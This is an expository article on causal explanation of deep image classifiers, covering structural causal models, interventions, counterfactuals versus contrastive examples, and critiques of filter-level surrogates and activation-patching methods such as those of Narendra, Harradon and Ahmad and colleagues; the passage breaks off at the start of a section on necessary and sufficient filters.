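# Causal explanation of deep networks: structural causal models, interventions and causal attribution for image classifiers

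## What a causal explanation of a neural network asks

A causal explanation of a neural network describes what the network's output would be if something were different. For a network that classifies photographs of faces as "old" or "young", this could be hair colour, a patch of pixels, or an intermediate number that the network computes. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, defines exactly what "different" means and provides rules for working out the effects of a change.

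An image classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and outputs a score for each label. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which compute their scores in layers. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights set during training. The network slides each filter across the layer's input. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, the filter's response, with high values wherever the input resembles the pattern in the weights. VGG19, a standard CNN, has 512 filters in some of its layers.

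The most familiar explanations of such a network are saliency maps, which display attributions, numbers that express how much each pixel or region contributes to a score. Many maps come from the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as a pixel changes slightly. Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, objected that these maps establish only a correlation, because they do not show what the network would do with part of the image masked out. This objection is a little too strong, since a gradient does describe the effect of a tiny change. Karimi also noted in *Position* (2026) that some researchers interpret attributions to input features as estimates of causal effects in individual cases. But the response to a tiny change in a pixel is a poor guide to the response when the pixel goes black, and a worse guide to how the score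 would change if the person had brown hair.

In November 2018, Narendra and colleagues at IBM Research proposed fitting a causal model to the responses of a network's filters and ranking the filters by how much accuracy the network loses when each one is set to zero. In *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (September 2019), Parafita and Vitrià proposed modeling the causes and effects among properties that people can name in an image, and measuring how the classifier's output changes when one of those properties changes. They call such a property a latent factor, though "concept" is the more common term.

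### Structural causal models

Both papers use the same formal object, a structural causal model (SCM). It consists of a set of variables, each with a rule for computing its value:

X := f(direct causes of X, noise term of X)

The noise term stands for everything that affects X but has no variable of its own in the model. Both papers adopt the version in which the noise terms are independent of one another. This amounts to assuming causal sufficiency, which means that no unmeasured common cause acts on two of the variables. The sign := marks an assignment, which runs in one direction only. For example, rain makes a floor wet, but drying the floor does not stop the rain.

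The causal graph has an arrow from every direct cause to its effect and, in this literature, no cycles. Parafita and Vitrià illustrate it with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory. The season affects whether it rains and whether the neighbours run their sprinkler, which they do only in dry seasons. Rain and the sprinkler each make the floor wet, and a wet floor is slippery.

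An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value regardless of its usual causes. It replaces the model's rule for X with the constant x, leaves every other rule unchanged, and deletes the arrows into X in the graph. Seeing the sprinkler on is evidence of a dry season, and so of no rain, but switching it on by hand regardless of the season is evidence of neither.

### Prediction, intervention, counterfactual

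A counterfactual concerns one observed case. Suppose it is summer, no rain has fallen, the sprinkler is on and the floor is slippery. Would the floor have been slippery with the sprinkler off? Calculating the answer takes three steps.

1. Abduction: infer the noise terms from the observed case. Whatever decides if rain falls on a summer's day had, on this day, a value that kept it dry.
2. Action: replace the rule for the sprinkler with "off".
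3. Prediction: recompute the remaining variables with the same noise terms. With neither rain nor sprinkler the floor is dry, so it is not slippery.

An intervention without abduction would give a weaker answer, because it might rain on another summer day. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) sorts questions by the steps they need. Interventional questions need no abduction, and purely predictive questions need no action.

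Narendra and colleagues list prediction, intervention and counterfactual in increasing order of difficulty. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) explains that each requires data or assumptions that the previous one does not. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved a general version: data of one kind almost never determine the answers to questions of a harder kind. In their invented medical example, doctors give a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. Only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure, and the drug helps them but harms everyone else. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet 25% would survive if officials gave the drug to everyone, and 40% would survive if they gave it to no one. A randomized trial would reveal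 the harm. No trial could directly answer the counterfactual question of what share of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug (about 2%, according to the full model), because no one can go back and treat those patients.

A neural network is easier to experiment on than a patient. Karimi describes a network without random elements as an SCM in which the variables are the layers and outputs, and the properties of the particular input serve as the noise terms. Anyone who has the network can rerun it on the same image with one internal value changed and see the new output.

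The convenience does not extend to every claim about networks. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that refuses some requests. If the numbers inside one layer predict refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer produces the refusal, since an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the numbers and the refusal. The researcher can test whether the layer matters by changing the numbers and observing the refusals, but the result holds only for the changes and requests tested.

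### Grey hair and the "old" score

A small invented example puts figures on the difference between seeing and setting. Let concept A be old age, with A = 1 for an old person and A = 0 for a young one, each with probability 0.5. Let concept B be grey hair. It is present (B = 1) with probability 0.8 if A = 1 and 0.2 if A = 0. A classifier gives each photograph an "old" score of

0.1 + 0.2A + 0.6B

The term 0.2A represents other marks of age in the picture, such as wrinkles. The causal graph has an arrow from A to B and one from each of them to the score. Four kinds of photograph result:

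| Person | Share of photographs | "Old" score |
|---|---|---|
| Old, grey hair | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Old, other hair | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Young, grey hair | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Young, other hair | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Someone who only observes would compare the average scores of photographs with and without grey hair. Of the people with grey hair, 80% are old, so their average score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. Of the people without it, 20% are old, so their average is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14, which is 0.72 lower.

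We can instead set the hair colour, as if dyeing everyone's hair, which leaves half the people old and half young. The average score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80 when everyone has grey hair and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20 when everyone has brown hair. Setting hair to grey rather than brown therefore raises the average score by 0.60, which is the weight of B in the classifier's formula.

The remaining 0.12 comes from confounding. Age is a confounder, a common cause of grey hair and of the score. The grey-haired group contains more old people than the other group, by 80% to 20%, and being old adds 0.2 to the score by way of the wrinkles: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The calculation with set values removes this surplus by giving old and young people the same weights in both averages. In symbols, where E stands for an average and the sum runs over the two values a of A:

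E[score | do(B = b)] = Σ P(A = a) × E[score | A = a, B = b]

Here confounding exaggerates a real effect by a fifth. In the drug example it turned a harmful treatment into an apparently good one.

### Counterfactuals and contrastive examples

In writing on explainable AI, "counterfactual" often has a second meaning. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people who receive an automated decision how their data would have had to differ for another result. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. The ideal explanation changes the data as little as possible, so finding it means searching for the input closest to the original that the classifier labels differently. "Contrastive example" is a clearer name for such an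 input because, as Wachter and colleagues point out, their method does not depend on knowing the causal structure of the world.

Suppose a face classifier labels a person "old" when the score exceeds 0.5, and an old person with grey hair scores 0.9. Someone looking for a contrastive example starts from the wanted label, "young", and finds that changing only the hair colour is enough, because the score falls to 0.3. Someone computing a counterfactual starts from a change and takes whatever label follows. Both arrive at the same photograph if the change is to hair colour, but their results differ if the change is to age. Wachter and colleagues hold all the other variables constant, so removing the wrinkles while keeping the grey hair gives 0.7, which is still "old". In the SCM, hair colour depends on age, so if this person had been young, the hair would most likely not have been grey, and the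 score would have been 0.1.

Parafita and Vitrià object that a contrastive image may contain changes included only because they make the real causal factor more likely. If a search alters a face to move its label towards "young", the result might show darker hair, smoother skin and no glasses, and a viewer could not tell which of these changes moved the label. The objection is much stronger for images, where a search can alter thousands of pixels together, than for a loan application in which it altered a single entry. Doing without causality also has a practical advantage. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes that the true causal model is often unknown, so somebody must estimate it from data or write it down with experts' help.

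Philosophers also discuss "backtracking" counterfactuals, which leave every causal rule intact and trace a change back to different noise terms. In *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) found that a contrastive example is a special case of these, in a model where the image is the only cause of the predicted label. Backtracking and intervention can produce different images. Kladny and colleagues used images of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes cause higher intensity. When they asked for a digit of higher intensity, backtracking also made the strokes thicker, whereas an intervention on intensity left the thickness unchanged and produced digits unlike any in the data. In the classical literature on causality, "counterfactual" refers to the interventional kind, and Parafita and Vitrià use it the same way.

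### The model and the world

Dyeing a person's hair grey raises the classifier's "old" score by 0.60 but doesn't change the person's age. The same act therefore has a causal effect of 0.60 on the model's output and zero on the true label.

The two can differ because the causal arrows may run in opposite directions. Kladny and colleagues stress that the image always causes the predicted label, since the classifier computes the label from it, while the true label may cause what the image shows or share a cause with it. For example, a disease causes a shadow on an X-ray, and the shadow causes the software's diagnosis. Painting out the shadow changes the diagnosis but has no effect on the disease. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) therefore restrict their analysis in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to the "causality of this technical input / output system". They distinguish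 an object's true features from the values fed into the algorithm, so that they can imagine changing the values while the object stays the same.

The two questions are easy to confuse because a feature can be useful for prediction without causing anything that matters. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), a feature's importance to a model does not show whether the feature is a cause of the target, an effect of it (as grey hair is of age), or neither. A feature can also add little to prediction even though manipulating it would have a large effect. *FADO* (2026), which trains a network to estimate from a table of data how manipulating each feature would change the outcome in the world, includes such a case. Which question to answer depends on who is asking. A biologist looking for a mechanism, an example from *True to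 the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), has no interest in the particular model that fit the data, whereas an auditor of a hiring system is interested almost only in the model.

Karimi goes further and argues that the true causal model is both necessary and sufficient for explaining AI systems. For some questions about a system, that is too strong a requirement. To compute the effect of setting an input, Janzing and colleagues need to know only that the inputs cause the output, which nobody disputes. The effect of setting a concept also depends on how concepts cause one another in the world. The figure of 0.60 describes the classifier, but its calculation relied on the fact that age causes grey hair. If grey hair caused ageing instead, setting it would also produce wrinkles, and its causal effect would be the full 0.72, even with every photograph and score unchanged.

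### Where to intervene

How much a researcher must know about the world thus depends on what the researcher changes. Changing a concept such as hair colour or the shape of an object gives an explanation that people can follow, but it requires the most knowledge. Hair colour can't be adjusted directly in a photograph, so someone has to decide which other features should stay the same, then produce a new image that changes the hair and preserves those features. In recent work, *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) trains a network so that the concepts active for an image are the ones that cause the network's output.

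Pixels are easy to set, and the classifier will return a score for any grid of numbers. Choosing the replacement values is difficult because the classifier may react to the replacement itself, such as a black square over a face. A single pixel also means very little to a person.

Every connection inside a network is known, and a researcher can overwrite the value of any hidden component, such as a filter, a layer or an individual unit. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) surveys the field devoted to finding components whose activity is causally responsible for a behaviour. Karimi considers this field a success for exact causal discovery but adds that nobody can understand billions of such parts, so researchers have to group them into fewer variables. In an early example of such grouping, Narendra and colleagues used one variable for each filter.

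## A causal model of a network's filters: Narendra et al.

Narendra and colleagues rank a network's filters using a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the network, instead of experimenting on the network each time. The surrogate is an SCM with one variable for each filter. It can estimate, for example, how much accuracy VGG19 would lose if one filter in its first layer stopped responding.

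### Turning filters into variables

Narendra and colleagues take the causal graph from the network's architecture. A convolutional layer computes its responses from those of the layer before it, so they make every filter in one layer a direct cause, or "parent", of every filter in the next. They therefore do not have to infer any arrows from data, which is often the hardest part of building a causal model.

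A single response can contain a thousand numbers or more. Narendra and colleagues reduce it to one number with a function φ (phi), of which they tried two versions. The binary version compares the response with a threshold and returns 1 or 0, which roughly records whether the filter responded to the image. The other version is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values:

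φ(R) = √(Σ r²), where the sum runs over every value r in the response R

A response with a 3, a 4 and zeros everywhere else has a norm of √(9 + 16) = 5.

The norm measures how strongly a filter responds, but it discards the arrangement of the values, which the next layer depends on. For example, suppose a response is a single row of four numbers, and a filter in the next layer adds up neighbouring pairs. The rows (3, 4, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 4) both have a norm of 5, but the first gives (7, 4, 0), with a norm of about 8.1, and the second gives (3, 0, 4), with a norm of 5. No rule that uses only the norm of the row can get both results right.

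The instruction "set the norm to 5" is ambiguous because its effect depends on which response with that norm replaces the original. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) explains that an intervention on an average is likewise not well defined, since many different changes in the details produce the same change in the average. A summary can still work in special cases, and *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes one in which a model of averages is an exact transformation of the detailed causal model. Averages are enough if, for instance, every detailed cause has the same total effect on what follows, but norms are not enough for a filter that responds to neighbouring pairs. Narendra and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by setting the norm only to zero, which requires every value in the response to be zero.

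The discarded arrangement also affects many filters in the next layer at once, so it is an unmeasured common cause of their norms. The surrogate therefore violates causal sufficiency, even though every part of the network can be observed.

### Fitting a rule for each filter

A causal model of yes-or-no variables often stores its rules as probability tables, with an entry for every combination of the parents' values. The table for a filter with 256 parents would need 2^256 entries, or about 10^77, and no collection of images could fill it. For each filter, Narendra and colleagues instead fit a regression, a formula that predicts the filter's value from its parents' values.

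To collect data, they run images through the network and record the value of every filter. They also run the network with a random 10% of the filters set to zero, which adds interventional data. Suppose filters A and B always respond equally to ordinary photographs, and filter C in the next layer always has twice the value of A. The rules C = 2A, C = A + B and C = 2B all fit the photographs, but only C = 2A is correct. Setting A to zero and leaving B alone brings C to zero, which rules out the other two. Choosing the filters at random serves the same purpose as assigning patients at random in a drug trial.

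### Ranking filters by lost accuracy

To estimate the effect of setting a variable X to the value x, the researchers replace the surrogate's rule for X with x. They then pass every image in a dataset D through the regressions, layer by layer, and average the resulting values of an output Y:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = (1/|D|) Σ Yᵢ

Here |D| is the number of images and Yᵢ is the value of Y that the altered surrogate computes for image i. For questions about classification, Y comes from the network's last layer.

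An invented surrogate with two filters shows the calculation. Its rule for the "cat" score is Y := 2A + B, and it labels an image "cat" if Y is above 3. The dataset consists of three photographs of cats, with these values:

| Photograph | A | B | Y | Y after do(A = 0) | Y after do(B = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Average | | | 6 | 2 | 4 |

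The network labels one of the three photographs correctly when filter A is set to zero and two when filter B is set to zero, so filter A is more important.

Narendra and colleagues apply this procedure to VGG19 and list the three most and three least important filters in each of nine layers. In the first layer, filters 15, 11 and 20 are the most important and filters 8, 55 and 10 are the least important. The list does not give the accuracy lost for each filter, so a reader can't tell how much more filter 15 matters than filter 8.

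Narendra et al. call the result "counterfactual importance", but the calculation is interventional because it leaves out abduction. To compute a counterfactual, they would record how far each regression's prediction was from the filter's real value on a given image, then keep those differences fixed while setting another filter to zero. With the differences added back, the surrogate would match the network exactly on every unaltered image. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) similarly correct a surrogate for a language model by adding back its errors on the prompt they want to study. They warn that an exact match on that prompt does not guarantee that the surrogate and the model use the same mechanisms.

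### Accuracy is a poor test of imitation

The ranking describes VGG19 only if the surrogate behaves like VGG19. As a check, Narendra and colleagues used the surrogates alone to classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and compared their accuracy with that of the networks. They did this for VGG19, for the deeper ResNet32 and for LeNet5, a small network from the 1990s. These are the results with the Frobenius norm, along with the lowest and highest agreement that each pair of accuracies allows:

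| Network | Network's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.910 | 0.902 | 0.812 | 0.992 |
| ResNet32 | 0.924 | 0.727 | 0.651 | 0.803 |
| LeNet5 | 0.706 | 0.830 | 0.536 | 0.876 |

Narendra and colleagues consider these accuracies reasonable and satisfactory. But the LeNet5 surrogate is more accurate than LeNet5, which is a bad sign because an explanation of LeNet5 should reproduce its mistakes. If both classified the same images, the surrogate was right and LeNet5 wrong on at least 12.4% of them.

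The same thing happens when researchers train a "student" network to imitate a "teacher". Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that a student can outperform its teacher only by failing to match it. In one experiment with a teacher and student of the same design, the student agreed with the teacher more often but became less accurate as it learned from more examples.

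Similar accuracies do not show good imitation either. Stanton and colleagues give the example of two independently trained models with accuracies of 75% and 95%, which must agree on at least 70% of the test images although neither imitates the other. The last two columns of the table come from applying this arithmetic to the CIFAR-10 results. The lowest possible agreement is the sum of the two accuracies minus 1, and the highest is 1 minus the difference between them. The VGG19 surrogate could have given a different label from VGG19 on anywhere from less than 1% to almost 19% of the images.

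Counting the images on which both give the same label would settle this. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines "target-model fidelity" as a surrogate's agreement with its target over a stated distribution of inputs. For a two-class classifier, it measures disagreement as the average of (g(x) − f(x))², where g(x) is the surrogate's probability for input x and f(x) is the target's. The formula does not use the true labels. As a further control, Stanton and colleagues suggest training a second student on an independent teacher and checking how often it agrees with the first teacher. If it agrees as often as the first student does, the agreement comes from general competence at the task.

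Conversely, high fidelity does not guarantee accuracy. *Faithful to What?* (2025) found linear surrogates that closely matched a network's outputs but predicted the real outcomes less accurately than the network. In some cases they did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

The VGG19 result, an accuracy of 90.2%, is puzzling for another reason. Narendra and colleagues approximate the rules with linear models, and a chain of linear models is itself linear. If each layer of regressions received only the previous layer's predictions, the whole surrogate would be a linear function of the norms of the 64 responses in VGG19's first layer. Linear models usually classify photographs poorly from so few simple measurements. Perhaps the network's real responses entered the calculation at a later layer, which would have made the test much easier.

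### How small errors add up

The binary version of φ failed the accuracy check. Narendra and colleagues predicted each filter's bit with random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, and these were correct 98.7% of the time on average. Yet the complete surrogate classified CIFAR-10 images less accurately than random guessing, which is right 10% of the time. The researchers suspect that reducing a filter's whole response to one bit loses too much information.

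Accumulated error probably contributed too. At 98.7% accuracy, a layer of 256 filters has 3.3 wrong bits on average. If the errors were independent, all 256 bits would be right for only 3.5% of images. Narendra and colleagues fitted the next layer's random forests to the network's real bits, but the forests then receive combinations of bits that the network might never produce.

The damage depends on how far an error spreads, which can't be determined from the average of 0.987 for each filter. Suppose each layer introduces errors in 1.3% of its bits, and each wrong bit causes two more in the next layer. The share of wrong bits then rises from 1.3% to 3.9%, 9.1%, 19.5% and, in the fifth layer, 40.3%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. If each wrong bit instead causes half a wrong bit on average, the share never exceeds 2.6%.

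The average could also overstate how well the random forests performed. If a filter's bit is 1 for 98.7% of images, a rule that always predicts 1 scores 0.987 without using the parents. Such a rule would not help predict the effect of changing a parent.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) measured this accumulation in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* They studied a newer kind of network, the vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them through a series of layers. They fitted replacements for one component in each of the network's 12 layers. Given correct inputs, the replacements captured about 91% of the variation in the components' outputs on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. When they replaced all 12 components and let the errors pass from layer to layer, the network's accuracy fell from 61.65% to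 51.12%. When they replaced only those in the last two layers, accuracy was 61.20%, because the errors had few layers left to spread through.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes "clean-input" tests, in which every replacement part receives the original model's values, from "error-propagating" tests, in which it receives the outputs of earlier replacements. Perfect replacements would score about the same on both. The 0.987 score comes from a clean-input test, and the accuracy below random guessing comes from an error-propagating test.

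Norms may work better than bits because a small error in a norm can remain small, whereas any error in a bit flips its value. A slightly wrong input to a linear formula shifts the prediction slightly, and errors in different directions partly cancel.

### Testing the response to an intervention

The filter ranking depends on how the surrogate responds when a filter's value is set to zero, so even perfect agreement with the network on ordinary images would not validate it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) states that, for surrogates of language models, changing the surrogate should have the same effect as changing the original. Narendra and colleagues do not test whether their surrogate meets this requirement. They could have set each filter in VGG19 itself to zero in turn, measured the accuracy, and compared the resulting ranking with the surrogate's.

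Evidence from language models suggests that the test matters. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models that answered yes-or-no questions about short texts. For a typical pair, one model's preference for "yes" or "no" accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. When the researchers removed one sentence at a time, the resulting changes in one model's preference accounted for only 45% of the variation in the other's changes. The gap narrowed, and even reversed, when they considered only questions that both models answered correctly, so part of the agreement on the unaltered texts came from both models being correct. These models were trained separately, whereas Narendra and colleagues fit their surrogate to the network and include some interventions in the data. That should help, but only a direct comparison could show how much.

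Ameisen and colleagues made such a comparison by applying the same changes to their corrected surrogate and to the language model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The discrepancies then grew considerably from layer to layer. The effect of a filter in VGG19's first layer passes through many layers before it reaches the label, so the surrogate's ranking of filters is probably least reliable in the early layers.

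A surrogate can also have the wrong causal structure. The graph that Narendra and colleagues use connects each layer only to the next one, which suits VGG19 and LeNet5 but not ResNet32. ResNets have shortcut connections, which *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced. A block of two or three layers computes F(x) from its input x, and the shortcut adds x, so the block's output is F(x) + x. The input therefore affects the output directly as well as through the block's layers, but the graph has no arrow for this direct effect.

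Setting every filter in the first layer of a two-layer block to zero makes F(x) zero in the network (ignoring any constants the layers add), but x still reaches the rest of the network through the shortcut. In the surrogate, every path from the image to the label runs through that layer, so all images receive the same scores. The missing arrows may help explain why the ResNet32 surrogate lost almost 20 percentage points of accuracy. ResNet32 is also the deepest of the three networks, so errors have more layers in which to accumulate.

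Extra arrows can also mislead. Ameisen et al. and Chatzoudis et al. use cross-layer transcoders, surrogates in which each part can contribute directly to all later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested this type of surrogate on a small artificial model with a known mechanism. The surrogate could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step effects and still match the model's behaviour.

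### What the surrogate adds

Narendra and colleagues argue that researchers can build the causal model once and use it to answer many questions. In model compression, they write, engineers typically remove parts of a network and retrain it to see how much performance suffers, whereas the causal model could predict the result without retraining. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey that covers their method, also describes ablation as removing a component and retraining, and calls it expensive and impractical.

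But setting a filter to zero in the network itself requires no retraining either. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) had already switched off each filter in turn and recorded the change in the network's error. *CausAdv* (2024) later removed filters from a network's last convolutional layer in a similar way. These measurements come from the network itself, so they don't depend on how faithfully a causal model represents it.

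The surrogate's remaining advantage is speed. Molchanov and colleagues count 4,224 filters in VGG-16, a close relative of VGG19, so testing each one takes 4,224 passes of the whole dataset through the network. They consider this much computation prohibitive. A surrogate that stores one number for each filter should run much faster, but building it requires collecting the data and fitting thousands of regressions. That effort is easiest to justify for questions about combinations of filters, since 4,224 filters form almost nine million pairs.

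A linear surrogate is badly suited to those questions. *Approximated Oracle Filter Pruning for Destructive CNN Width Optimization* (2019) warns that removing one filter can change the relative importance of the others, because the filters in a layer form a highly non-linear system. For example, two filters might detect the same edge, so that removing either does little harm but removing both does a lot. But in a linear surrogate, removing two filters from the same layer always changes a score by the sum of their separate effects. Narendra and colleagues recognise the general problem and suggest more flexible regressions, which might make the surrogate suitable for more complex questions.

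Better regressions would not solve a further problem with using the surrogate for compression. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, trained about 37,000 models to test whether a network's error just after filters are removed predicts its accuracy after retraining. They used a rank correlation, which would be close to −1 if a smaller initial error reliably led to higher final accuracy. In a tiny network for handwritten digits, the correlation was as strong as −0.76 when they removed a fifth of the filters in one layer. It was 0.02 for ResNet56 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for VGG19 on CIFAR-100. The surrogate estimates the damage before retraining, so even a perfect estimate would be almost no help in predicting which compressed VGG19 would perform best after retraining. It could still help with compression methods that skip retraining, for which Feng and colleagues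 consider the immediate damage a valid guide.

Narendra and colleagues also propose using the surrogate to predict how well a network would perform on a new task without further training, and how its accuracy would change with different training settings. They describe their work as preliminary, acknowledge that the current method largely assumes a fixed dataset, and suggest trying other versions of φ. The assumption of a fixed dataset is a serious obstacle to predicting performance on a new task, because new images can produce combinations of responses that were absent from the data used to fit the regressions. The effect of different training settings is even harder to predict, because retraining changes the network's weights, and with them the correct rule for every filter, while the surrogate has no variable for the training settings.

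## Testing hidden components by changing the network itself

A researcher can overwrite a component's activation (its output on a particular image) in the network itself, instead of fitting a surrogate, and then run the remaining layers. The resulting change in the score is exact for that image and replacement.

### Choosing the replacement

The researcher still has to decide what to put in the activation's place. Suppose a photograph's "cat" score is 3 + 0.5h, where h is the strength of one filter's response. For a certain photograph of a cat, h is 10 and the score is 8. The filter's average over the whole dataset is 8, and its value for a certain photograph of a dog is 2. The effect on the score depends on which value replaces the 10:

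| Replacement for h | New score | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 5 |
| Dataset average (8) | 7 | 1 |
| Value from the dog photograph (2) | 4 | 4 |

All these effects are correct, but they measure different things. Zeroing the filter (ablation) removes everything it adds to the score, including what it adds for almost any photograph. Using the average instead removes only what sets this photograph apart from a typical one. Using the value from the dog shows how much of the difference between the two photographs passes through this filter. Stanford AI Lab's introduction to such methods lists other options, including a slightly altered copy of the original activation.

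A replacement can also create activations that no image would produce. If a filter always responds with either 0 or 16, replacing its response with the average, 8, gives it a value it never has. A value copied from a dog image may never occur alongside the other filters' values for a cat image. The later layers were trained only on activations from real images, so a large drop may come from their reaction to an unusual combination rather than from the filter's ordinary role.

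Activation patching copies an activation from a network's run on one input into its run on another. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), it builds on the same logic as causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

### Editing compressed activations: Harradon et al.

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, tried to avoid unnatural activations by editing a compressed version of the network's activations. They also doubted that individual activations are the right variables. Inserting two layers whose weight matrices are inverses of each other would leave the network's output unchanged, even though the activations between those layers could be any linear mixture of the originals.

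They therefore trained autoencoders at several depths of an image classifier. These small networks compress the classifier's activations into a code and then reconstruct the activations from it. The code consists of "feature images", which Harradon and colleagues treat as candidate concepts. Training penalised differences between the original and reconstructed activations, and between the class probabilities that the rest of the network computes from each. The second penalty had far more weight, so the reconstruction could differ from the original where this did not affect the classification. Further penalties favoured sparse, smooth feature images that a person might be able to interpret.

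To collect data, Harradon and colleagues ran images through the network and zeroed each feature image with probability 0.1. They averaged each feature image to a single number and sorted the numbers into two bins, "high" and "low". They then fitted a Bayesian network, a causal graph with a table of probabilities for each variable. In this graph, the concepts at one depth depend only on those at the previous depth.

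Their measure of importance compares an intervention with no intervention. For a concept C with values c:

effect of c = P(output | do(C = c)) − P(output)

expected effect = Σ P(C = c | evidence) × effect of c

Suppose half of all images contain a concept, and the classifier outputs "pedestrian" with probability 0.9 when we set the concept to present and 0.3 when we set it to absent. With no confounding, the overall probability is 0.6, so the effects of presence and absence relative to it are +0.3 and −0.3. If we know only that the classifier output "pedestrian" for an image, the concept is present with probability 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. The expected effect is therefore 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15. Removing the concept would lower the probability by much more, 0.6, so the expected effect does not measure the damage from an ablation.

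Harradon and colleagues applied the method to VGG19 on photographs of 200 bird species, and to VGG16 and a small six-layer network on photographs of pedestrians. In VGG16, the largest expected effect was 0.175. The effect was 0.097 for a feature that seemed to trace a person's outline and only 0.0007 for one that seemed to respond to feet. They named these features by looking at the images on which each responded most similarly. They do not say what the strongest feature responds to, and a feature can be important in a network without matching anything people have a word for.

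The study gives little evidence that its estimated effects are accurate. It includes no comparison with other methods and does not report how often the Bayesian network's predictions match the classifier's. The interventions take place in the real network, but the effects are calculated from a fitted model that reduces each concept to two levels. This is much like the one-bit version of the filter surrogate, which classified images worse than chance. Harradon and colleagues expect the decoder to turn an edited code into natural activations, but the decoder was trained on the codes of real images, and a code with one feature image missing may be unlike any of them.

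### Cutting connections: Ahmad et al.

Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, measure every effect directly on the network by intervening on its connections, so they need no fitted model. Starting from the output for one class, such as the digit 3, they cut its connection from each node (a filter or a single unit) in the last hidden layer, one at a time, and record how the class's score changes on images of that class. Nodes whose removal significantly lowers the score are "critical", and nodes whose removal raises it are harmful. They then move back one layer, cut only the connections that lead into critical nodes, and repeat this layer by layer towards the input.

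Cutting one of a filter's connections can give a different result from ablating the whole filter. Suppose a filter adds 3 to the score through a critical node and subtracts 2 through a harmful one. Ablating the filter lowers the score by 1, but cutting only its connection to the critical node lowers the score by 3.

Ahmad and colleagues call an effect significant if it passes a t-test at a threshold of 0.05. The test compares the average effect with its variation between images. Each effect is exact for its own image, so the test only checks whether the effect extends to other images of the class. Passing is weak evidence that a node is important, because a tiny average effect will pass given enough images, and about 50 out of 1,000 nodes with no average effect will pass by chance.

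To check that the results do not depend on the intervention, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times on four networks, weakening connections to leave between about 1% and 50% of the signal. Between 98% and 100% of the nodes appeared in every run. This is limited evidence of robustness, because multiplying all the effects by a constant does not change their significance. If halving a signal has about half the effect of removing it, the t-test gives the same result in both cases. Replacing the signal with its average or with a value from another image would have been a harder test.

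Ahmad and colleagues also turned the critical nodes' responses into saliency maps and compared them with those of established methods, including Integrated Gradients and RISE, which masks parts of the input at random. When the researchers added slight noise to the image, their maps changed the least. Part of this stability comes from using the same critical nodes for every image of a class. To test faithfulness, they measured how quickly the class probability fell as they replaced the most relevant patches of the image with average values. On two small datasets, their method did better than most of the others and tied with one called Excitation Backprop. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, all the methods performed comparably.

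The most direct evidence comes from masking the critical nodes. For ten ImageNet classes, accuracy fell drastically when the researchers masked fewer than 20% of a class's critical nodes. Even masking half of a class's critical nodes removed at most 3.8% of the network's nodes. A useful control would be to mask the same number of random nodes, which would show how much of the drop depends on which nodes are masked.

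### Necessary and sufficient filters

A filter can be enough to produce a prediction without being needed for it. Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, therefore give each filter two scores. Let p be the probability that the network assigns to a class. For a group of filters in one layer:

necessity = (p − p without the group) / p

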